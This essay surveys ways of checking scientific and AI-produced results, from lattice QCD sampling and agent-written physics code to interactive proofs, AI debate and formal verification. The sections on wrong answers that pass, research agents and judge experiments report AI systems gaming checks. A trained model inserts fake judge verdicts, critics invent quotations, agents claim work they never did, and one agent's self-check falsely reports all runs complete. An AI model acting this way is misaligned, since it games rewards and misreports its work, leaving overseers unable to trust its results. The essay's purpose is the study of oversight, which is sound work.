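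In November 2026, Lees, Poireau and colleagues published *A New Precise Measurement of the e⁺e⁻→π⁺π⁻(γ) Cross Section*, a reanalysis of collisions from the BaBar experiment. The difficulty, they explain, is separating pairs of pions from pairs of muons. BaBar's 2009 analysis identified the particles from their traces in the detector. The new one uses the different angles at which pions and muons tend to come out, and estimates the proportion of each by fitting the overall pattern of angles.

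Theorists can calculate the rate for muon pairs very accurately, so these pairs provided a test with a known answer. Lees and colleagues kept the results blind until they had confirmed that the ratio of measured to predicted muon pairs was the same at all energies. The ratio was 0.992 ± 0.007, close to the expected 1.

BaBar's new two-pion contribution between 0.3 and 1.4 GeV is 525.9 ± 5.2, up from 513.3 ± 3.8 in 2009. Where the experiments' energy ranges overlap, the new result is 0.9 standard deviations from CMD-3, 4.2 from KLOE and 3.0 from BESIII, an experiment in China. It is also consistent with the lattice calculations. CMD-3 therefore no longer looks like an outlier, although BaBar's combined result of 517.8 supports it less strongly than the new result alone.

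Nobody has yet explained why KLOE and BESIII are lower, or why CMD-3 differs from CMD-2. One possible cause is the treatment of extra photons. BaBar, KLOE and BESIII all study collisions in which the electron or positron first emits a photon, and the particles sometimes emit more. An earlier BaBar study found that Phokhara, a standard program for simulating these collisions, did not predict the extra photons correctly. The new BaBar analysis keeps events with extra photons, which makes it less sensitive to this problem. KLOE and BESIII also used Phokhara, so it could have caused errors in both. Unknown particles could also be affecting the collisions, but the disagreement among the experiments suggests an overlooked experimental detail instead.

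### Using a neural network to draw the samples

Conventional programs produce new configurations by making many small changes to old ones, so on fine grids they can take a very long time to reach one that is substantially different. Physicists have therefore trained neural networks to generate whole configurations at once. A trained network will make some configurations too often and others too rarely. People can't detect this by looking at individual configurations, which may all look realistic.

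In 2019 Michael Albergo, Gurtej Kanwar and Phiala Shanahan showed how to correct the bias with an accept–reject step, a technique that dates from the 1950s. They used a type of network for which a program can calculate q(φ), the probability density with which the network generates a configuration φ. Suppose the latest configuration in the sample is φ and the network proposes φ′. The program accepts the proposal with probability

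min{1, [exp(−S(φ′)) q(φ)] / [exp(−S(φ)) q(φ′)]}.

If it rejects the proposal, it adds another copy of φ to the sample.

Suppose the sample should be 80% configuration A and 20% configuration B, but the network proposes each half the time. The program always accepts a move from B to A, but accepts a move from A to B only a quarter of the time, because 20% is a quarter of 80%. Once the sample has the right proportions, it keeps them, because moves from A to B happen on 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 10% of steps, and moves from B to A happen on 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 10%.

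If the network is bad, the accept–reject step rejects most of its proposals, which slows the calculation, but the average still approaches the correct value. Physicists therefore don't have to prove anything about how well the network has learned. Such a guarantee is unusual in machine learning. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) describes a general shift from guarantees built into an algorithm to checks made after training, because large models are too complicated for anyone to prove much about them.

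Researchers who use a neural network to propose configurations in lattice QCD have to assume that it can propose every configuration that matters. For example, a theory might have two equally likely groups of configurations, with some quantity equal to +1 in the first and −1 in the second, so that its true average is 0. If the network has learned the first group perfectly and never proposes the second, the program will accept every proposal and return an average of +1 with no statistical error. If the network proposes the second group once in a billion tries, the average will eventually be right, but a real calculation will probably end before then.

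Physicists can look for a missing group by starting from configurations made by a conventional program. If the network almost never generates the starting configuration, q(φ) is tiny, so the program rejects nearly every proposal and visibly gets stuck. Physicists can also alternate the network's proposals with conventional updates. Both methods can still miss a group, because conventional programs also sometimes stay in one group for a very long time on fine grids.

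The formula also relies on correct values of S and q. If the code for S has a mistake, the program will sample from the wrong theory. The accept–reject step cannot correct errors from the grid spacing, the box size or the code that measures the finished configurations.

### Measurement code written by AI agents

*LQCDMASTER* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to write that measurement code. A physicist describes a quantity in ordinary language, one agent drafts a plan for the physicist to review, and another turns the plan into a program. The hardest part is often listing every way to pair quarks with antiquarks, each with the correct sign. The language model passes this task to an ordinary program that works out the pairings by fixed rules.

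Gao and colleagues tested the system, LQCDMaster, on 70 tasks for which experts had written reference programs. With GPT-5.4 as the language model, 63 of its programs matched the experts' results to about 12 decimal places. The results could agree this closely because each pair of programs measured the same randomly sampled configurations. With different samples, statistical noise could have hidden a small mistake.

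Three other programs differed from the reference only by an overall sign, because they followed a different convention. The last four were wrong. Each of these was meant to measure how a baryon, a particle made of three quarks, responds when something acts on one of its quarks.

The four wrong programs had passed automatic code checks and completed their test runs without an error. Only the comparison with the experts' programs revealed the mistakes. In lattice QCD, a program with one wrong index can run normally and return plausible numbers for the wrong quantity.

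Requiring a reference program takes away much of the time saved. Experts need about eight hours to write a program for one of these baryon tasks, compared with 11 minutes for LQCDMaster. A new quantity has no reference program until somebody writes one. Gao and colleagues did this for a measurement that nobody had made before, and the two programs agreed within statistical uncertainties, which is a looser standard than agreement to 12 decimal places. Writing a reference by hand would be much harder for the triton, a nucleus of one proton and two neutrons, because the calculation has 2,880 pairings.

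A program written with a different language model could serve as a reference that requires less work from experts. When Gao and colleagues repeated the test with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 56 programs matched the experts', three differed by a sign and 11 failed. Only one of those failures was on a baryon task of the kind that GPT-5.4 had got wrong four times. Comparing the two models' programs would therefore have exposed at least three of GPT-5.4's four errors without any expert code. DeepSeek also failed on five similar tasks for mesons, particles made of a quark and an antiquark, mostly because it had assigned the wrong types of quark. GPT-5.4 got all of the meson tasks right.

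## Overseeing AI results that come without a ready check

The physicists who tested LQCDMaster caught its wrong programs by comparing them with programs experts had written. People who use AI systems for other work seldom have an expert's version to compare with. Some of the methods from mathematics and physics still help, but which ones depends on what the AI system produced.

### Four outputs and the checks they allow

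An AI might produce a change to a sorting routine, a statistical analysis of a survey, a prediction that a molecule will bind to a certain protein, or a forecast of how a new tax will affect employment.

| Output | Exact specification? | Cheap test? | Known constraints | Second route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting routine | Yes, a short one | Yes, run it on many lists | No item may vanish or appear twice | Compare with the old routine |
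| Survey analysis | Only once someone fixes the plan | Partly, on simulated data | Subgroups must add up to the total | A second analyst starts from the raw data |
| Binding prediction | Yes, for a given laboratory test | No, the test takes a laboratory | The laws of chemistry | A different prediction method |
| Tax forecast | No | No | Budgets and populations must add up | Other forecasters, often with the same data |

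The sorting routine is much like a mathematical result, because a programmer can state in a line or two what a correct output is. Most code changes have vaguer requirements, and programmers rely on tests that cover only part of what they want. Eigner and colleagues mention that when researchers made the tests in a standard coding benchmark more thorough, a substantial share of the solutions that had passed the original tests failed the new ones.

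The survey analysis has a right answer only after someone decides which people to include, which statistical test to use and how to correct for making many comparisons. Some requirements also go unstated. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that an analyst shouldn't calculate hundreds of subgroup results and then report the most surprising one. Grosso and colleagues describe a partial remedy for faulty methods in physics. Physicists simulate an experiment, run the whole analysis on the simulated data, and see whether it recovers the truth they put in. This works as long as the simulation resembles reality in the ways that matter.

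A laboratory test can settle whether a drug molecule binds to its target, so the main obstacle is cost. A company can test dozens of candidates but not millions. Binding is also only a proxy for whether the drug helps patients.

The tax forecast is the hardest to check. Nobody can observe what employment would have been without the tax, and a forecast that gives an outcome a 70% chance is compatible with either result. People can score a forecaster on hundreds of past questions, but that record may be a poor guide to accuracy on an unusual new policy. Other AI models can give a second opinion, though they tend to make the same errors.

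### Wrong answers that pass

Mathematicians and physicists mostly guard against accidental mistakes, but training or selecting an AI system to pass a check also favours wrong answers that pass it.

Suppose a check accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, and an AI system answers 20,000 questions, half of them correctly. The check accepts 10,000 right answers and about 100 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right about 99% of the time.

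Now suppose that whenever the system lacks the right answer, it can submit up to 100 different wrong ones, stopping when one passes. If each independently has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The same check now accepts about 6,300 wrong answers along with the 10,000 right ones, so only about 61% of accepted answers are right.

Training can have the same effect without an explicit search. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. The judge's approval kept rising, but the model's accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned to declare problems flawed and to insert comments written as if they were the judge's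 verdict. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One defence is to withhold a second check from the system. If that check also passes 1% of wrong answers, and the two checks miss different errors, only about 63 of the 6,300 wrong answers pass both. But the withheld check becomes less reliable if developers retrain the system each time it does badly, or keep whichever version does best, because this selects for passing that check too. They then need fresh test cases, which are hard to get in fields with few known answers.

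Developers can also limit retries. Allowing five tries instead of 100 lowers the chance that a wrong answer gets through from 63% to about 5%. But the limit also excludes right answers that would have come on later tries, and working code often takes more than five. The limit doesn't help if the system can privately test candidates on a copy of the check.

A third option is to choose at random which parts of an answer to inspect, after the system has committed to it. If a tenth of the steps in an argument are wrong, 44 random checks will find at least one wrong step 99% of the time. But one wrong step is enough to invalidate a proof, and if only one step in 10,000 is wrong, 44 checks will find it less than 0.5% of the time.

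### Research agents that check their own work

When an AI agent reports a research result, readers need to know how many attempts came before it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined the disclosures for 24 systems. Most of the systems do AI research, and all but two date from the era of language models. Twenty (83%) came with their code, but only nine (38%) came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Sixteen came with an explanation of how the reported results were selected, but for the other eight, readers cannot tell how many attempts preceded a result.

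One person coded the systems from the full papers. A second person recoded ten of them from the abstracts alone and agreed with the first 90% of the time about released materials, but only 60% about selection. The gap between 83% and 38% is therefore more reliable than the count of sixteen. Ding and colleagues also didn't test whether the released code runs.

Nine of the systems use their results to decide what to do next. Seven of them rely on an internal score, a benchmark or an automated reviewer, and an eighth comes with no evidence of how its feedback works. CAMEO, a materials-science platform from 2020 that predates language-model agents, is the only one that uses physical measurements to choose the next experiment.

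*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the quality of AI agents' research. Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine AI agents received the conditions and the original papers, code and data, with no time limit. None of their 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the honesty part of the test. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work the agent had not done.

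One failed integrity item was enough to fail a paper. GPT-6 Astra passed all the integrity items on 11 of its 15 papers, and nearly 98% of the individual items. GPT-6 Astra also did the grading, so its lead over the other models deserves some caution. Newer models did better than their predecessors, which suggests that developers are reducing this weakness. Claude Opus 5.5 passed the integrity test on four papers and Claude Opus 5 on none.

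Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs by hand, and in 58 of them the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, but took the list of runs from the launch script instead of the plan. The program therefore reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although the four missing experiments had never started.

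### Interactive proofs

Spot checks can miss a single wrong step. An interactive proof avoids this problem by forcing a prover who makes one false claim to keep making false claims until the verifier can check one. GIMPS adapted such a proof to replace its second runs.

The sum-check protocol is a good example. Let p(x, y) = x + 2xy + 3y, and suppose a prover claims that p sums to 11 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The values are 0, 1, 3 and 6, so the correct sum is 10.

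1. The verifier asks for p(x, 0) + p(x, 1) as a formula in x. The true formula is 4x + 3, and its values at 0 and 1 add up to 10. To support the claim of 11, the prover has to send a different line, such as 5x + 3.
2. The verifier picks a random whole number from 0 to 100 for x, say 10. The false line gives 53 there, and the true one would give 43. Two different lines cross at most once, so at most one of the 101 choices would have let the lie escape.
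3. The prover now has to defend the claim that p(10, 0) + p(10, 1) = 53. The verifier asks for p(10, y) as a formula in y. The true formula, 23y + 10, gives a total of 43, so the prover has to lie again and sends 23y + 15.
4. The verifier picks 7 for y. The prover's formula gives 176, but the verifier calculates p(10, 7) = 171 directly and rejects the claim.

The verifier evaluated p once instead of four times. With 30 variables, p would have more than a billion cases, but the verifier would still need only 30 rounds and one evaluation. If p contains no squares or higher powers and the random numbers are drawn from a trillion possible values, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 30 in a trillion. Even a prover who made a million false claims would have at most a 0.003% chance of getting one accepted.

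The number of solutions to a SAT problem is a sum of this kind, so a prover can use a longer version of the protocol to show that the problem has no solutions. The verifier doesn't need to read a petabyte of logs, but the prover may still have an enormous amount of work to do.

Developers can also train a model to supply the proof. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum call these "self-proving models" (Chen, Kalai and Xi, *How to Avoid Debate*, 2026). A simple case needs only one message. Asked for the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, a model could answer 21 and add that 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21. The verifier confirms that 21 divides both numbers. Any common divisor must also divide the left-hand side of the equation, so none can be larger than 21. The verifier guarantees that even a badly trained model cannot prove a wrong answer, though such a model may fail to prove its right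 ones. The drawback, according to *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), is that people have to design the verifier by hand for each kind of problem.

Sum-check also needs a formula, because its last step uses p(10, 7), which is not one of the four cases in the sum. A formula has a value there, but a lawyer who can say whether each clause of a contract is sound has no answer for a case that isn't a clause. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that the main theorems about interactive proofs are false when the computation can consult a "black box" such as human judgement.

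Chen and colleagues recover part of the theorems' guarantees by assuming that the conclusion is robust, meaning it would stay the same if a small fraction of the human judgements were wrong. The verifier can then spot-check those judgements. In the most efficient version of their method, the number of human judgements needed depends on that fraction and not on the length of the computation. A contract may not meet the robustness condition, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions.

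### Debate between AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second AI system to look for flaws in the first one's answer. The two systems argue for different answers, and a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. In a small experiment, two agents competed to influence an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

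Debate between AI systems is meant to reduce a huge question to one a person can answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one system writes a large code change and the other claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step. The second disputes a step that calls a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can check which version the company runs without understanding the rest of the code.

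Irving and colleagues suggested, by analogy with complexity classes, that debate with optimal play could let a judge settle far more problems than the judge could check from a single written answer. But their theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which real models don't have. In "doubly efficient" debate, proposed in 2023, the honest side does little more work than solving the problem would take, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. A person judges only a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is. The theorem assumes that a debater can write out an argument complete enough for people to check all of it, given enough time.

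Few real arguments are that complete, and skipping details leaves a debate open to obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into claims so hard that neither side can find the false one, even if both know it exists, so an honest opponent cannot show where the argument fails.

Prover–estimator debate changes the opponent's job to estimating probabilities. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into smaller ones, and the estimator, Bob, gives each a probability of being true. Alice must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. If she has hidden a flaw so well that neither she nor Bob can find it, she can't reliably show that Bob's low probabilities are wrong, and Bob wins.

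However, Alice can win with a true claim only if she can find a stable argument for it, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. The theorem also shows only that Bob can win on average, with a strategy that may depend on Alice's. In an earlier version of the paper, the definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the paper's current authors found and fixed it. The 2023 paper has a Lean proof of one of its main theorems, the one that allows for inconsistent human judgements.

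Li and colleagues handle the same class of problems with a simpler protocol. Suppose Alice's claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and she says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has about a one in four chance of catching her. Alice may have to defend that paper with 99 smaller claims, and so on. After three such levels there are almost a million claims at the bottom, but following a single random path down to one of them has about a 1/64 chance of exposing a lie. Checking roughly 300 paths, each of which takes one human judgement, gives a 99% chance of catching her.

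If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support her, one false entry would overturn the conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to errors. Honest debaters lose on some true claims where the evidence is nearly balanced, but honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better.

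Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally capable systems, at least one of them truthful. The theorems prove that an honest debater could win, but not that training will produce one. They also don't cover debaters who win by manipulating the judge, so researchers have to run experiments to learn how people and models behave.

### Experiments with judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to choose between a true and a false statement on unfamiliar technical topics. About half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, left accuracy at about 50%.

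Debate helped, but many judges were still wrong afterwards, and random guessing would have scored 50%. Weighted votes among several judges did better, at 65.3%. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the increase on those questions, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Results with AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could have been due to chance.

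Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest a reason for such differences. They had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to coding problems and logic puzzles. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an organisation could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

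Kenton and colleagues tested debate in training, where the risk of selecting for persuasive wrong answers is greatest. They had the same model also act as a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it, and then stayed near that level instead of falling. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

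The critic needed a word limit. Without one, it won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long answers. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Adding a round in which the solver could reply restored much of the lost accuracy. In these experiments, the critic made it harder for the solver to exploit the judge, but training also selected for tricks by the critic.

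### Checking work without seeing it

A person can't always look at the disputed step, because the data may be confidential. A company might want to show a partner that it has a molecule that passes certain laboratory tests, but not reveal the molecule's structure. Cryptographers call a proof "zero knowledge" if the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true.

In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved that no method can verify every computation that relies on an outside source of answers while keeping the secret behind the result hidden, even if the verifier can take longer than the computation itself. Suppose a company wants to convince a partner that it has a molecule that passed certain tests, without revealing the molecule's structure. If it has no such molecule, it can pick one at random, invent passing results and otherwise follow the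 protocol honestly. Its messages are then exactly what an honest company would send if that molecule had passed. The partner can detect the fraud only by having the molecule tested, which requires knowing its structure. Any protocol that catches this fraud must therefore also let the partner learn the structure of an honest company's molecule.

The proof treats test results as random, but similar molecules often behave alike, so it doesn't rule out special methods for particular tests. The proof also extends to debate. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it, and if only the honest one knows it, a similar argument applies.

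Chiesa and colleagues also found that the problem can be avoided if the laboratory digitally signs each result. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, the company can then prove in zero knowledge that it holds signed results that support its claim. The partner can check the proof quickly, without an opposing debater or a robust conclusion. But the laboratory still sees the molecule, and the partner has to trust that the laboratory did the test well, because a signature proves only where a result came from.

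### How far can formal verification go?

Some researchers hope to replace most of these partial checks with proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others, proposes that AI systems should come with a proof that they meet a safety specification, relative to a mathematical model of the world.

The case for formal proof has become stronger as AI systems have made proofs easier to produce. A specification can be far shorter than the program it describes, and it is worth proving that a program meets even a partial one, such as a rule that it never sends customer data outside the company. If the proof checker's kernel is sound, it will also reject every wrong proof, no matter how many a system submits. Ding and colleagues observe that the clearest successes among AI research systems that outsiders can audit, such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve,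 pair a language model with an automatic verifier.

Other researchers think that writing the specification is the hard part. Suppose a programmer specifies that a sorting routine must return a list in order but forgets to require that the list contain the original items. A routine that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and an AI system trained to produce verified code could easily find it. The proof that the routine meets the specification would be valid, so rechecking the proof would not reveal the mistake.

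Eigner and colleagues argue that people must make some of these choices. If an author writes that "the largest value is 0.37", no program can determine whether they meant an exact or a rounded figure. Their procedure checks both readings as separate claims, and a person then states which one was intended. In a small trial, an ambiguous claim was true on one reading and false on the other. They also list claims that their tools do not cover, including empirical claims that must be tested against data.

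How much formal verification helps depends on the output. A condition missing from the sorting routine's specification is easy to add once somebody notices it, and other programmers can reuse the specification. A survey team can set its plan in advance and have a program prove that the analysis follows it, but the proof won't show that the sample represents the population. A proof about the molecule would rest on a model of how proteins behave, which only laboratory experiments can test. A proof could confirm that the tax forecast follows from its assumptions about how employers respond, but economists' disagreements are usually about those assumptions.
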